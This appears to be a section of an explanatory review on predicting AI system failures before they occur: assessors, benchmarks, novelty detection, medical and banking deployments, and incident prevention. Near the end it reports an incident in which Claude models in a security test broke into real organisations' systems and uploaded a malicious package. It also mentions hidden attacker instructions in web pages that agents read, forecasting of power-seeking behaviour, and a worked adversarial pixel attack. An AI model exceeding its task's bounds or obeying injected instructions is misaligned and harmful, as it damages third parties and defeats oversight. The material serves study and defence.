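Prunty and colleagues compare an ability to the height an athlete can jump. Someone who can clear two metres will fail at three. But their survey measured how important employees considered each ability, not how much of it the work demands. The suitability scores can therefore rank systems, but they can't show whether even the best one is good enough. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial.

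The scores were also of little use for matching systems to activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Employees gave high weights to planning, knowledge and language for almost every activity, so the strongest system overall was nearly always the best choice. The order of the other four systems varied slightly. For example, GPT-4o-mini ranked highest of the four for building rapport.

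#### A test on artificial agents

To check the method, the team created 20 artificial agents with known abilities, simulated their answers to the benchmark questions, and tried to recover the abilities from the answers. The correlation between the true and recovered values averaged 0.84 across the eight abilities, ranging from 0.76 to 0.92. When the team compared pairs of agents for suitability, they ranked the more suitable one first 90% of the time.

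However, Prunty and colleagues generated the artificial agents' answers with the same model that they then used to analyse them. The model assumes that abilities combine in a particular way, which the agents followed exactly but real systems may not. Prunty and colleagues accept that the test shows only that their procedure can recover abilities if this assumption is correct. They did not compare the suitability scores with how well the six systems performed real work.

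Employees recruited through companies and those recruited online gave similar weights to the abilities needed for each activity. But both groups described how humans do the work, and an AI system may do it differently. The researchers give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning, while current systems often succeed by matching patterns they have seen before. A system that plans badly might therefore look unsuitable for programming but still write good code.

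An employer could test whether the scores help in choosing tasks by giving the systems a sample of real tasks from both high-scoring and low-scoring activities and recording the results. If the systems did equally well on both, the scores would not help. Either way, the employer would have the records needed to train an ordinary assessor.

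## Whether predictions hold for new inputs and new systems

An assessor learns how particular systems did on particular inputs, and both can change after training. Suppose the receipt reader's records cover receipts of up to 40 lines, and the reader got 70% of the longest ones right. A random forest used as the assessor averages the results of similar training cases, so it will also forecast about 70% for a 200-line receipt, however badly the reader does on it. The owner can't tell from that forecast that the assessor's training data included no receipts that long.

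Inputs or systems can be new in four ways. The system may get a new task, such as reading invoices instead of receipts. It may be tested on a new benchmark, where the subject, wording and scoring can all differ at once. The owner may replace or update the system. Someone may also alter an input to make the system fail.

### New tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the first two kinds of novelty with ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a question requires. In one test they withheld whole tasks from the assessor's training but could leave in other tasks from the same benchmark. In a harder test they withheld whole benchmarks. The table gives the preprint's average AUROC over 15 language models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, with the average gap between predicted and observed success rates in brackets.

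| Questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, from familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1 points) | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.805 (3.2) |
| From withheld tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.740 (4.7) |
| From withheld benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.692 (12.1) | 0.480 (11.4) |

The published version has almost the same results for demand ratings, with AUROCs of 0.811 on withheld tasks and 0.747 on withheld benchmarks, according to its supplement.

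On new benchmarks, the fine-tuned model kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing, while the demand ratings kept nearly three-quarters of theirs. This is the best evidence for rating demands, because a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in a law exam as in a chemistry test, but a pattern in the wording may not.

The assessor using word vectors did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.398, so it usually ranked a random failure above a random success. It may have learned associations between words and difficulty that reverse on new benchmarks.

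The scoring method may also have contributed. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 30 of 100 on another. An assessor that is trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, and learns only the average of its training data, will forecast 30% for every question on the easy benchmark and 90% for every question on the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each benchmark but 0.19 over all 200 questions. If the researchers pooled the forecasts for all withheld benchmarks, the same effect would lower every figure in the table's last row. The comparison between the three methods would still be fair, but the 0.48 for word vectors would not be evidence that they rank questions wrongly within a benchmark.

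#### The larger drop for reasoning models

The demand-based assessor's predictions on new benchmarks were worse for models that reason at length before they answer. The table shows its AUROC for five of the 15 systems, the last three of which are reasoning models.

| System | Success rate | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
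| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.676 |

The AUROC was lower on withheld benchmarks than on withheld tasks, by 0.05 to 0.12 for the six reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the other nine.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why prediction gets worse on unfamiliar data. First, the training questions cover few of the possible combinations of demands. Eighteen demands with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations, and the study has 16,108 questions, many from benchmarks whose demands hardly overlap. Second, there are too few very hard questions. The strongest models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so the assessor is trained on too few of their failures to learn where their limits are.

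Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why AUROC fell more for reasoning models. All 15 systems answered the same questions, so the gaps in coverage were the same for each. A shortage of hard questions might explain the result for o1, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B succeeds about as often as GPT-4o, and its AUROC fell more than four times as much as GPT-4o's. The 7B model fails on nearly half of the questions, so the assessor had plenty of its failures to learn from. Reasoning models' success may depend more on things that vary between benchmarks, such as how much working a problem needs, but the study did not test this.

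Assessors trained on the full set of ratings learned some patterns that applied only to their training benchmarks. The full set's lead over the six most useful ratings almost disappeared on withheld benchmarks (AUROC 0.747 versus 0.742, according to the supplement). For o1, the six ratings did better than the full set (0.737 versus 0.710). The researchers picked the six using results from all the benchmarks, which gives those six ratings a slight advantage. Even GPT-4o's single rating of a question's difficulty had an AUROC of about 0.70 on new benchmarks.

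Zhou and colleagues expect that more varied training questions could make an assessor as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar tasks, but they have not yet shown this. For now, an assessor used on a new kind of work will probably give weaker rankings and less reliable probabilities. For GPT-4o, the average gap between forecast and observed success rates grew from 1.4 percentage points on familiar tasks to 5.8 on new benchmarks, which is enough to matter to an owner who refuses every instance with a forecast below 95%.

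#### From MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard

PredictaBoard shows how such a loss can affect a refusal policy. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their assessors on MMLU-Pro, then tested them on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The table gives the largest share of questions that any model-assessor pair could accept at each required accuracy.

| Required accuracy | MMLU-Pro (familiar) | BIG-Bench Hard (new) |
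|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.8% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 0% |

An owner who required 90% accuracy could use the best pair on only about 230 of the 5,761 new questions and would have to send the rest to a person.

The fall from 22.2% to 4.0% exaggerates the effect of novelty, however, because the two columns cover different models. The researchers had GPT-4o's results only for MMLU-Pro, where it was in all five of the best pairs at 90% accuracy. For the 38 other models, the share handled at that accuracy fell from at most about 12% on MMLU-Pro to 4%.

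The best assessors also changed between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the leading pairs all used text features from a large OpenAI model, while the best result on BIG-Bench Hard at 90% accuracy came from FastText, an older and simpler method for turning words into numbers. An owner who chooses an assessor by its record on familiar questions may therefore choose the wrong one for new work. Simpler features do not always do better on new work, however. In the ADeLe study, word vectors were the worst of the three methods on new benchmarks.

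### Forecasting for a new system

A new system has no past results on which to train an assessor. An assessor trained on another system's results might still be useful, because models often fail on the same questions, but it can't predict where the new system will differ. Adding the system's name as an input does not solve this. Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor on all 15 systems, with a label to identify each, and it predicted no better than the separate assessors. A label for a sixteenth system would not help, because the assessor was not trained on any results with that label.

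*100 instances is all you need* replaces the label with a short test. Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted a description that works for any language model, including those whose developers keep the size and design secret. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the results of many older models on a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Choose about 100 of those questions as reference instances.
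3. Describe each older model by its results on the reference instances, as a list of 100 ones and zeros.
4. Train a single assessor to predict any older model's success on any question, from that list and from features of the question's text.
5. Run the new model on the 100 reference instances, mark its answers, and give the resulting list to the assessor.

The forecast for a model *m* on a question *x* is then

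*p̂* = *h*(*g*(*m*), *f*(*x*))

where *g*(*m*) is the list of results, *f*(*x*) is the description of the question and *h* is the trained assessor. The new model does not have to attempt *x*, and nobody needs to know the answer to it.

Suppose there are only three reference receipts: a short printed one, a short handwritten one and a long printed one. Several older readers scored 1, 0, 1 on them, and all of these readers then failed on most other handwritten receipts. If a new reader also scores 1, 0, 1, the assessor will predict that it will fail on handwriting too, although the new reader has attempted only one handwritten receipt.

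The researchers tested the method on two collections. HELM-Lite has 4,285 questions and the results of 30 models from various companies. KindsOfReasoning, which the researchers assembled from 22 existing datasets, has 37,529 questions and the results of 14 OpenAI models. They chose new systems that were quite different from the old ones. On KindsOfReasoning, the assessor trained on the results of GPT-3.5 and earlier models, then predicted the success of four versions of GPT-4. On HELM-Lite, it predicted the success of eight models from Anthropic and Meta after training only on other companies' models.

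#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

On new questions from familiar datasets, the method did only slightly worse than an assessor built specifically for the new model. That assessor needed the new model's results on 26,270 questions from KindsOfReasoning, or 3,000 from HELM-Lite, while the method needed results on 100. The method also nearly always matched or beat two alternatives that used less data. One trained only on the new model's 100 results, and the other pooled the older models' records without testing the new model, so both sources of information were useful.

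Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as choosing them with statistical methods meant to find the most informative ones. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 questions.

The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers withheld one type of question at a time, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. No method was consistently best, and most predictions were poor. In some of these tests, one or both of the alternatives that needed fewer resources beat the new method. With randomly chosen reference questions, the AUROC on arithmetic fell below 0.4 in some cases. The specific assessor also did badly on several types of question, despite having the new model's results on thousands of other questions, so the unfamiliar questions were a bigger obstacle than the unfamiliar model.

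Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict, but their experiments don't establish this because the assessors used only numerical summaries of each question's text. They acknowledge that other features might work better, and later results with demand ratings support this. Predictions from those ratings still reached an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o on entirely new benchmarks, although the two studies used different questions and can't be compared directly.

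#### When a system changes under the same name

A short reference test also lets a model's owner check it with little effort after an update. The owner can rerun the 100 questions, compare the answers with the earlier ones and give the assessor the new list of results.

Such a check will detect a broad change more reliably than a narrow one. Suppose an update makes the system misread one kind of receipt that makes up 1% of the total. A random sample of 100 receipts has a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including none of that kind. Even if the sample includes one, a single new error could easily be mistaken for chance. The owner can reduce this risk by adding more examples of the rare cases where an error would do the most harm.

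### Letting the assessor abstain

If an assessor cannot make a good forecast for an unfamiliar instance, it should at least not make a confident one. The owner can add a novelty detector, which measures how far an instance is from the training data, and accept the assessor's forecast only when that distance is small. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Meta-Learning and Novelty Detection for Machine Learning with Reject Option* (Drapal, Silva-Filho and Prudêncio, 2024) combines novelty detection with meta-learning, which is learning from the records of other learning systems, to reject instances on which a system is likely to fail.

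A simple detector finds the training instances most similar to the new one and averages their distances from it. The builder does the same for familiar instances held out of training and sets a limit that 95% of these averages fall below. If the new instance's average exceeds the limit, the assessor abstains and the instance goes to a person. Otherwise, the owner applies the usual threshold to the success probability.

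The detector can flag familiar receipts and miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose 1,000 receipts arrive, 20 of them in a new format, and the detector flags 16 of the 20. It will also flag 5% of the 980 familiar receipts, or 49. A clerk then receives 65 receipts, about three-quarters of them familiar, while the four unfamiliar receipts that the detector missed still get a forecast. A looser limit would save the clerk time but let more receipts in the new format through.

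An unfamiliar input can still be easy. A good receipt-reading system may handle a new format without trouble, in which case a novelty detector that flags the format sends away work the system could have done. The detector can only pick up differences that its features describe. If those features are a receipt's length and the darkness of its print, the detector will treat a receipt in a foreign currency as ordinary.

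A detector that uses demand ratings would have to measure the distance between a new question's ratings and those of the training questions, instead of looking for exact matches. There are 100 trillion possible combinations of ratings, so a new question can easily have a combination that no training question had. If the detector rejected every such question, there might be few left for the assessor to assess.

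### Inputs altered to deceive

Lolaev and colleagues use the example of an altered stop sign to argue for early assessment. The failure it causes is dangerous, but an ordinary assessor would be unlikely to predict it.

Suppose the assessor learned from thousands of photographs of unaltered signs that the classifier fails mostly in fog, in the dark and at long range. The altered sign is close to the camera on a clear day, so the assessor forecasts a high chance that the classifier will be correct.

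An assessor that receives every pixel could make the same mistake. Imagine a simple classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and answers "stop" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a stop sign has a total of 1.5. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by

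10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

to −0.5, and the classifier no longer answers "stop". Each change is tiny, but all 10,000 push the same way.

If the assessor also adds up weighted pixels, with weights of the same size but unrelated signs, about half of the attacker's changes raise its total and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The assessor's total typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the classifier's, and its forecast barely changes.

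A novelty detector may not help, because the altered photograph differs from the original by only 0.02 per pixel, while two ordinary photographs of stop signs might differ by 0.2. Real classifiers and assessors are more complicated, and an assessor that resembles the classifier might react more strongly to the alteration. But the attacker could then choose changes that fool both.

Calibration does not protect against an attacker either, because it describes how often the system fails when signs arrive in the usual way. If 10,000 such signs each have a 99% forecast of success, about 100 of them will cause failures. An attacker who finds those 100 can make the system fail every time by using only them.

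The builder can add altered inputs, and the system's actual results on them, to the assessor's training records. The assessor may then recognise similar alterations, but an attacker who knows this can look for a different kind. Attackers could also use the assessor's predictions of failure to find and exploit the system's weaknesses. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but expect safety researchers to gain more from finding and fixing the same weaknesses first. That seems reasonable if the owner can repair the system, but less so if the assessor is public and the system is not repaired.

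### Agents on long tasks

An agent encounters much of its new input only after a run has started. An assessor can examine a request to repair a program beforehand, but not the error messages, missing files and web pages the agent will come across. One of those pages may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, which a forecast made before the run from the harmless request can't take into account.

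Small errors in a forecast also grow with the length of the task. An agent that must get 50 steps right, each with a 99% chance of success, will finish the task 61% of the time. If the chance is 98%, it will finish only 36% of the time. A builder who assumes 99% when the true rate is 98% would overestimate the success rate of the whole task by about 24 points. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Agents that check their work can do better, but then the forecast also has to cover how often they notice their errors.

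The evidence so far on predicting agents' failures is discouraging. Pacchiardi et al. cite a 2024 paper by Bansal et al., *Challenges in human-agent communication*, which reported that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent. Agents' own forecasts are not a good substitute, because Kaddour et al. and Suvarna et al. found that they were overconfident.

An assessor trained on agents' past results could correct such a constant bias, since it would learn how often the agents succeed. The studies of ADeLe and PredictaBoard don't show whether it could also predict which tasks an agent will complete, because both used questions that a model answers in a single response. Zhou and colleagues note that their collection contains few tests of dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions.

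Long tasks also produce records slowly. The terminal benchmark on which Suvarna and colleagues compared repeated attempts has 100 tasks. If an agent succeeds on half of them and an assessor has an AUROC of 0.75, that figure's margin of error is about 0.10. A test of that size could show that the assessor is better than guessing, but not whether it is as good as the demand-based assessor for GPT-4o or barely better than a single rating of difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would give a better estimate of the agent's success rate on each one, but would not show how well the assessor predicts results on new tasks.

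## When a predicted failure becomes a prevented incident

Lolaev and colleagues claim that assessing a system before it gives its output can prevent incidents. An assessor only produces a forecast, though, and several other things have to go right before a forecast saves anyone from harm:

1. The failure is predictable from what is known before the run.
2. The forecast is about harm, and not only about wrong answers.
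3. The warning comes while there is still time to act.
4. Someone acts on it.
5. A safer alternative exists.
6. The warnings do not make people careless about the instances that get none.

The table follows 100 hypothetical harmful failures through the main steps. The 46% is the share of GPT-3's failures that an assessor caught in *Reject Before You Run*, and the other two percentages are made up.

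| Step | Share | Failures remaining in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures if there were no assessor | – | 100 |
| The assessor flags the instance | 46% | 46 |
| Someone heeds the flag | 80% | 36.8 |
| The alternative turns out to be safe | 90% | 33.1 |

About 33 of the 100 failures are prevented. Of the other 67, the assessor misses 54, people ignore the warning in nine, and the alternative goes wrong in four. The number prevented would rise to only 41 if people heeded every flag, but to 72 if the assessor flagged every failure.

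The real number of prevented failures could easily be lower. GPT-3's failures were mistakes in reformatting dates and phone numbers, and an assessor may be worse at spotting failures that hurt people. An instance that is hard for the system may also be hard for the person who takes over. If the alternative is safe for only 70% of the flagged instances, it prevents about 26 failures.

### Forecasting harm instead of error

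In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues accept that chance limits any forecast. Another driver may swerve into a self-driving car, which nobody could have known when the journey began. But they argue that a forecaster only needs to predict whether the car will arrive safely, which is much easier than predicting every turn and braking point. This is a good reply when failures have a pattern, such as trouble in fog, but it doesn't help with the swerving driver or with conditions missing from the assessor's training records.

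Even a perfect forecast of a system's errors can fail to predict harm, because a system can cause harm without making an error. The swindler's deepfake tool, for example, worked as its designers intended. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a classification of failures written at Microsoft, includes cases where a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a translation system has a 5% chance of making a mistake in a poem and the same chance in the instructions on a medicine bottle. An assessor that forecasts only correctness would treat the two translations alike. If one in 1,000 mistakes in poems hurts someone and one in five mistakes in medicine instructions does, the chance of harm is 0.005% for the poem and 1% for the instructions. An owner who tolerates a 0.1% chance of harm should let the system translate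 the poem and send the instructions to a person.

Zhou and colleagues reply that an assessor can forecast safety as well as correctness. They describe a company that inspects every prompt to a language model, predicts whether the answer would break its safety rules, and rejects the prompt if so. The assessor would learn from the safety scores of earlier answers to similar prompts. Scoring works well when a reader can recognise the harm in the output itself, as with an insult. The translated instructions are harder to score, because somebody would have to find out what happened to the patients.

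#### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which a forecast of task success would not have helped. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems. The models were told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

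Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. An assessor trained on earlier tests would probably have predicted that such capable models would break in successfully, although their skill at the task also increased the damage they could do.

Forecasting harm instead of success might not have helped either. If the assessor had received the same task description as the models, it too would have treated the targets as simulated. The builder could have added the network connection's status as an input, but anyone who thought to check the connection could have unplugged it. The signs that the targets were real appeared only during the run, so a monitor watching the models work had a better chance of detecting the problem than any forecast made beforehand.

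### Time and authority to act

A warning has to come before the harm, but it doesn't always have to come before the system runs. For example, a prescription has no effect until a pharmacy receives it, so a doctor can safely check it after the system has written it.

Utah is testing how far doctors can reduce their checks on AI prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. The app uses facial photographs and structured medical information to choose among preapproved treatments. It offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne.

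The pilot has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample every week. Only the first stage lets the doctor block a harmful prescription before it reaches the patient. Later reviews can still stop a treatment that causes trouble after weeks of use, but may be too late for a patient who has a bad reaction on the first evening.

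The first stage also says little about rare failures. If 3% of the app's prescriptions were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be

0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 4.8%

A clean record is therefore consistent with a true rate of harm of almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, almost 300 of every 10,000 prescriptions would be harmful. If the 500 patients in the second stage also had no problems, the upper limit would fall to about 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000.

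According to Nolla Health, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. That figure doesn't establish how many recommendations were good, because doctors may disagree about a cream when either choice would be fine, or agree on a bad one.

#### What an assessor could add

ASCO AI in Oncology describes safeguards consisting of doctors' reviews and fixed limits on what the app may prescribe, but no forecast for each patient. A example with made-up numbers illustrates what a forecast might add in the third stage. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them harmful, and a doctor has time to check 50. A random sample of 50 has a 23% chance of including at least one harmful prescription. On average, the weekly samples include one harmful prescription every four weeks, and the doctor sees it only after the patient has received it.

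Now suppose an assessor picks the 50 riskiest prescriptions and the doctor checks those before the app issues them. If those 50 include 46% of the harmful prescriptions, the doctor stops about two a week. The pilot would still need a small random sample, because only that would show what the assessor had missed.

To forecast harm, such an assessor would need records of how serious each mistake was. A separate Utah pilot is already collecting similar records. Its software, made by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal, and reviewers rate the risk of any case where doctor and software disagree, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the ratings so far range from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An assessor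 trained to treat all disagreements the same would mostly learn to predict harmless ones.

Doctronic's software must also pass a case to a doctor if it is complex, involves conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. People wrote this rejection rule in advance instead of learning it from results. It is easy to inspect, but it can cover only the dangers its writers thought of.

#### Who can stop the system

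A person who receives a warning may not have the power to act on it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board can only advise, and the state declined. The state replied that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still reviewing every decision, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety targets. Whoever runs an assessor faces the same question of who may overrule a forecast and on what grounds.

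Legal liability gives companies a reason to take warnings seriously. Zhou and colleagues point out that liability applies when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk, and a recorded forecast of failure makes it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's outputs. Liability could also discourage a company from building an assessor, because without one it would have no forecasts that it could be blamed for ignoring.

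### Whether the alternative is safer

Refusing an instance helps only if what happens instead is better. Nolla Health argues that some of its patients would otherwise wait a long time for care or go without it, so for them the alternative to a slightly risky prescription might be no treatment. The system's owner therefore has to compare its chance of failure with that of the alternative, as in the rule for a junior model that can hand work to a fallible senior one.

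*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, which compares the reliability of an AI system and clinicians in diagnosing from medical scans. CoDoC uses past patients' records, which include the AI system's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, to learn at which scores the AI system is more reliable than the clinicians. It then uses the score for each new scan to decide whether to accept the AI system's verdict or send the scan to the clinicians.

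CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms on UK breast cancer screening records than the usual procedure, in which two clinicians read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of the five AI systems in the study.

These results support the idea that a safer alternative often exists and that a simple rule can find it. But CoDoC needs the AI system's score, so it chooses after the system has run and isn't an assessor. The study also used past records, so it changed nobody's treatment.

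A later Swedish trial, MASAI, did change how clinicians read patients' scans. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which an AI system rated each scan's cancer risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans, and two read those it rated riskiest. Cancers found between screenings are often ones that the screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, according to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026.

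That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI group would do no worse, and it succeeded. The AI system in MASAI predicts cancer, not its own mistakes, so the trial doesn't measure the value of an assessor. It does show that researchers can count harms to test a rule for dividing work between machines and people.

### Warnings about changes to a bank's software

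The closest thing to an assessor that forecasts incidents directly comes from outside AI. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, before engineers changed the computer systems of the Dutch bank ING, whether the change would cause a serious interruption or loss of service. The changes included software updates and network repairs, and the inputs included the written description of the change, the team responsible and the equipment involved. The systems being changed were not necessarily machine-learning systems, but the task is otherwise much like an assessor's.

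The data covered about 175,000 changes over one year, of which about 2.4% caused an incident. The researchers trained the models on the first eight months, used the next two to set the warning threshold, and tested the models on the last two. The table compares three models with the bank's existing rules. Precision is the share of flagged changes that caused an incident.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Weighted recall |
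|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| HGBC | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| LightGBM | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Weighted recall, in the last column, is the share of all changes that the model classified correctly, whereas recall normally means the share of incidents that a model catches. The weighted version averages the share of incidents caught with the share of harmless changes correctly let through, weighting each by the size of its group. Because harmless changes are by far the larger group, a model that never flagged anything would score about 0.98. If the team also applied its extra weight for serious incidents, this model would still score about 0.9, much the same as LightGBM.

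LightGBM probably caught far fewer than 91% of incidents. If 2.4% of the 30,000 changes in the test caused incidents, or 720 changes, the precision and weighted recall imply that LightGBM flagged about 2,000 changes and caught around 40 of the 720. If the incident rate in those two months was 1%, it caught about one in six.

The comparison with the bank's rules is also uncertain. The paper reports that the rules have a weighted F2 of 0.88, a measure that combines precision and recall. By the paper's own formulas, a method with a weighted recall of 0.56 could reach an F2 of at most about 0.7, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Judging by the AUROCs, which are better evidence, the models seem to rank changes somewhat better than the rules do.

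#### When most warnings are false

Even XGBoost, the most precise of the models, raised 19 false alarms for every correct warning. Kapel and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention. In the illustrative chain, people heed 80% of flags, which would be optimistic here.

Reviewing warnings can be worth the cost even when most are false alarms. The paper cites an estimate that a failure of computing infrastructure may cost $100,000 an hour. If reviewing a change costs $500, then 20 reviews cost $10,000, which is justified if they have at least a one-in-ten chance of preventing a one-hour failure. Kapel and colleagues recommend ranking changes by score, so that experts can concentrate on the few at the top and give the model feedback on which warnings were useful.

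The reviewer also has to know what to do about a warning. Engineers can improve a vague plan or prepare a better way to undo the change, but if the warning arises from the equipment's bad history, they can only take more care. The models come with explanations of which inputs raised the score, but as Kapel and colleagues acknowledge, these describe correlations. Rewriting the description of a change might lower its score without making the change safer.

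### How warnings can make people careless

Kapel and colleagues also suggest that changes with low scores could go ahead with less oversight. This would save time, but if the model misses most of the changes that cause incidents, those changes would also get less oversight.

In the illustrative chain, suppose that users caught 40 of the 100 harmful failures by checking outputs themselves before the owner introduced the assessor. If they now stop checking and trust every unflagged instance, the assessor prevents 33 failures and users prevent none, so seven more people suffer harm than before. If users keep checking as carefully as before, they catch about 22 of the 54 failures that the assessor missed, which brings the total prevented to 55.

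In a related criticism of human oversight, Zhou and colleagues argue that a driver who can't tell in time when to take over provides only a "false sense of security". An assessor could tell the driver when to take over, but a bad one would add to the false reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that people need this kind of help. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants judged an AI system as they would judge a person. They distrusted the system after one mistake on a question that seemed easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. They also tended to give the system either every task or none.

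Dreyfuss and Raux argue for showing users explicit confidence signals or an outside assessor's forecasts. This might correct both kinds of misjudgement, provided the display shows how many failures the assessor misses. Unlike a green tick, a label such as "94% likely to be correct" leaves the user with a reason to check the output.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

The worst failures may happen only once in a million uses. By the same calculation as in the Utah pilot, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. An assessor can't learn from failures that nobody has observed, and as Zhou and colleagues note, predicting rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

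Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for near-failures instead. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so each query has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. They call this the elicitation probability. Testers can calculate it for a specific harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece, without waiting for the model to write the text.

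The forecast uses only the highest of these probabilities. If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the highest among *n* queries, the method assumes that

−ln(−ln *p<sub>n</sub>*)

rises in a straight line as the logarithm of *n* increases. In other words, if *p<sub>n</sub>* is written as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, then *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, so *k* is 6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, so *k* is 4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies *k* by two-thirds. After three more increases, *k* is about 1.2, so the riskiest of a million queries should have about a 6.5% chance of producing the instructions. A tester who had run each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

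In their experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. Their forecasts could cover up to 1,000 times more queries than the tests had used.

The method depends on future queries resembling the test queries. People trying to obtain the instructions will search for wordings that work, and may find a dangerous one much sooner than ordinary users would. The method also forecasts how bad the worst query will be without identifying that query, so it can't replace an assessor that decides which instances to refuse. It is more useful before release, when a developer can still fix the model or limit how many people use it.

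A developer can also try to make failures easier to foresee, which is the aim of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026). Zhou and colleagues mention two such proposals for language models. One is to penalise mistakes on easy tasks more than mistakes on hard ones during training, so that failures occur where users expect them. The other is to train models to decline tasks they can't do. Either could reduce performance.

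### Counting incidents that did not happen

No published study appears to have measured how many incidents an assessor prevented. Research on assessors measures how well they forecast, or how much accuracy improves when a system refuses some instances. Kapel and colleagues tested their models on past changes, so no engineer acted on the warnings, and the study could not show whether acting on them would have helped.

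Acting on an assessor's warnings makes its value harder to see. Suppose it flags a change at the bank, and an engineer finds the fault and repairs it. The change then causes no incident, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Kapel and colleagues propose retraining their model every day on the latest results. If the records leave out the engineer's repair, the model will gradually learn to rate such changes as safe and stop flagging them.

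Comparing incident counts from before and after the assessor's introduction can also mislead, because the bank might have had a quiet year or made fewer changes. ING's data included a period when the bank restricted changes and supervised them strictly.

A randomised trial would avoid these problems. The assessor would score every instance, but staff would see the warnings for only a random half. Both halves would keep the usual safety checks. The difference in the number of incidents between the halves would include the effects of missed failures, ignored warnings, bad alternatives and careless users.

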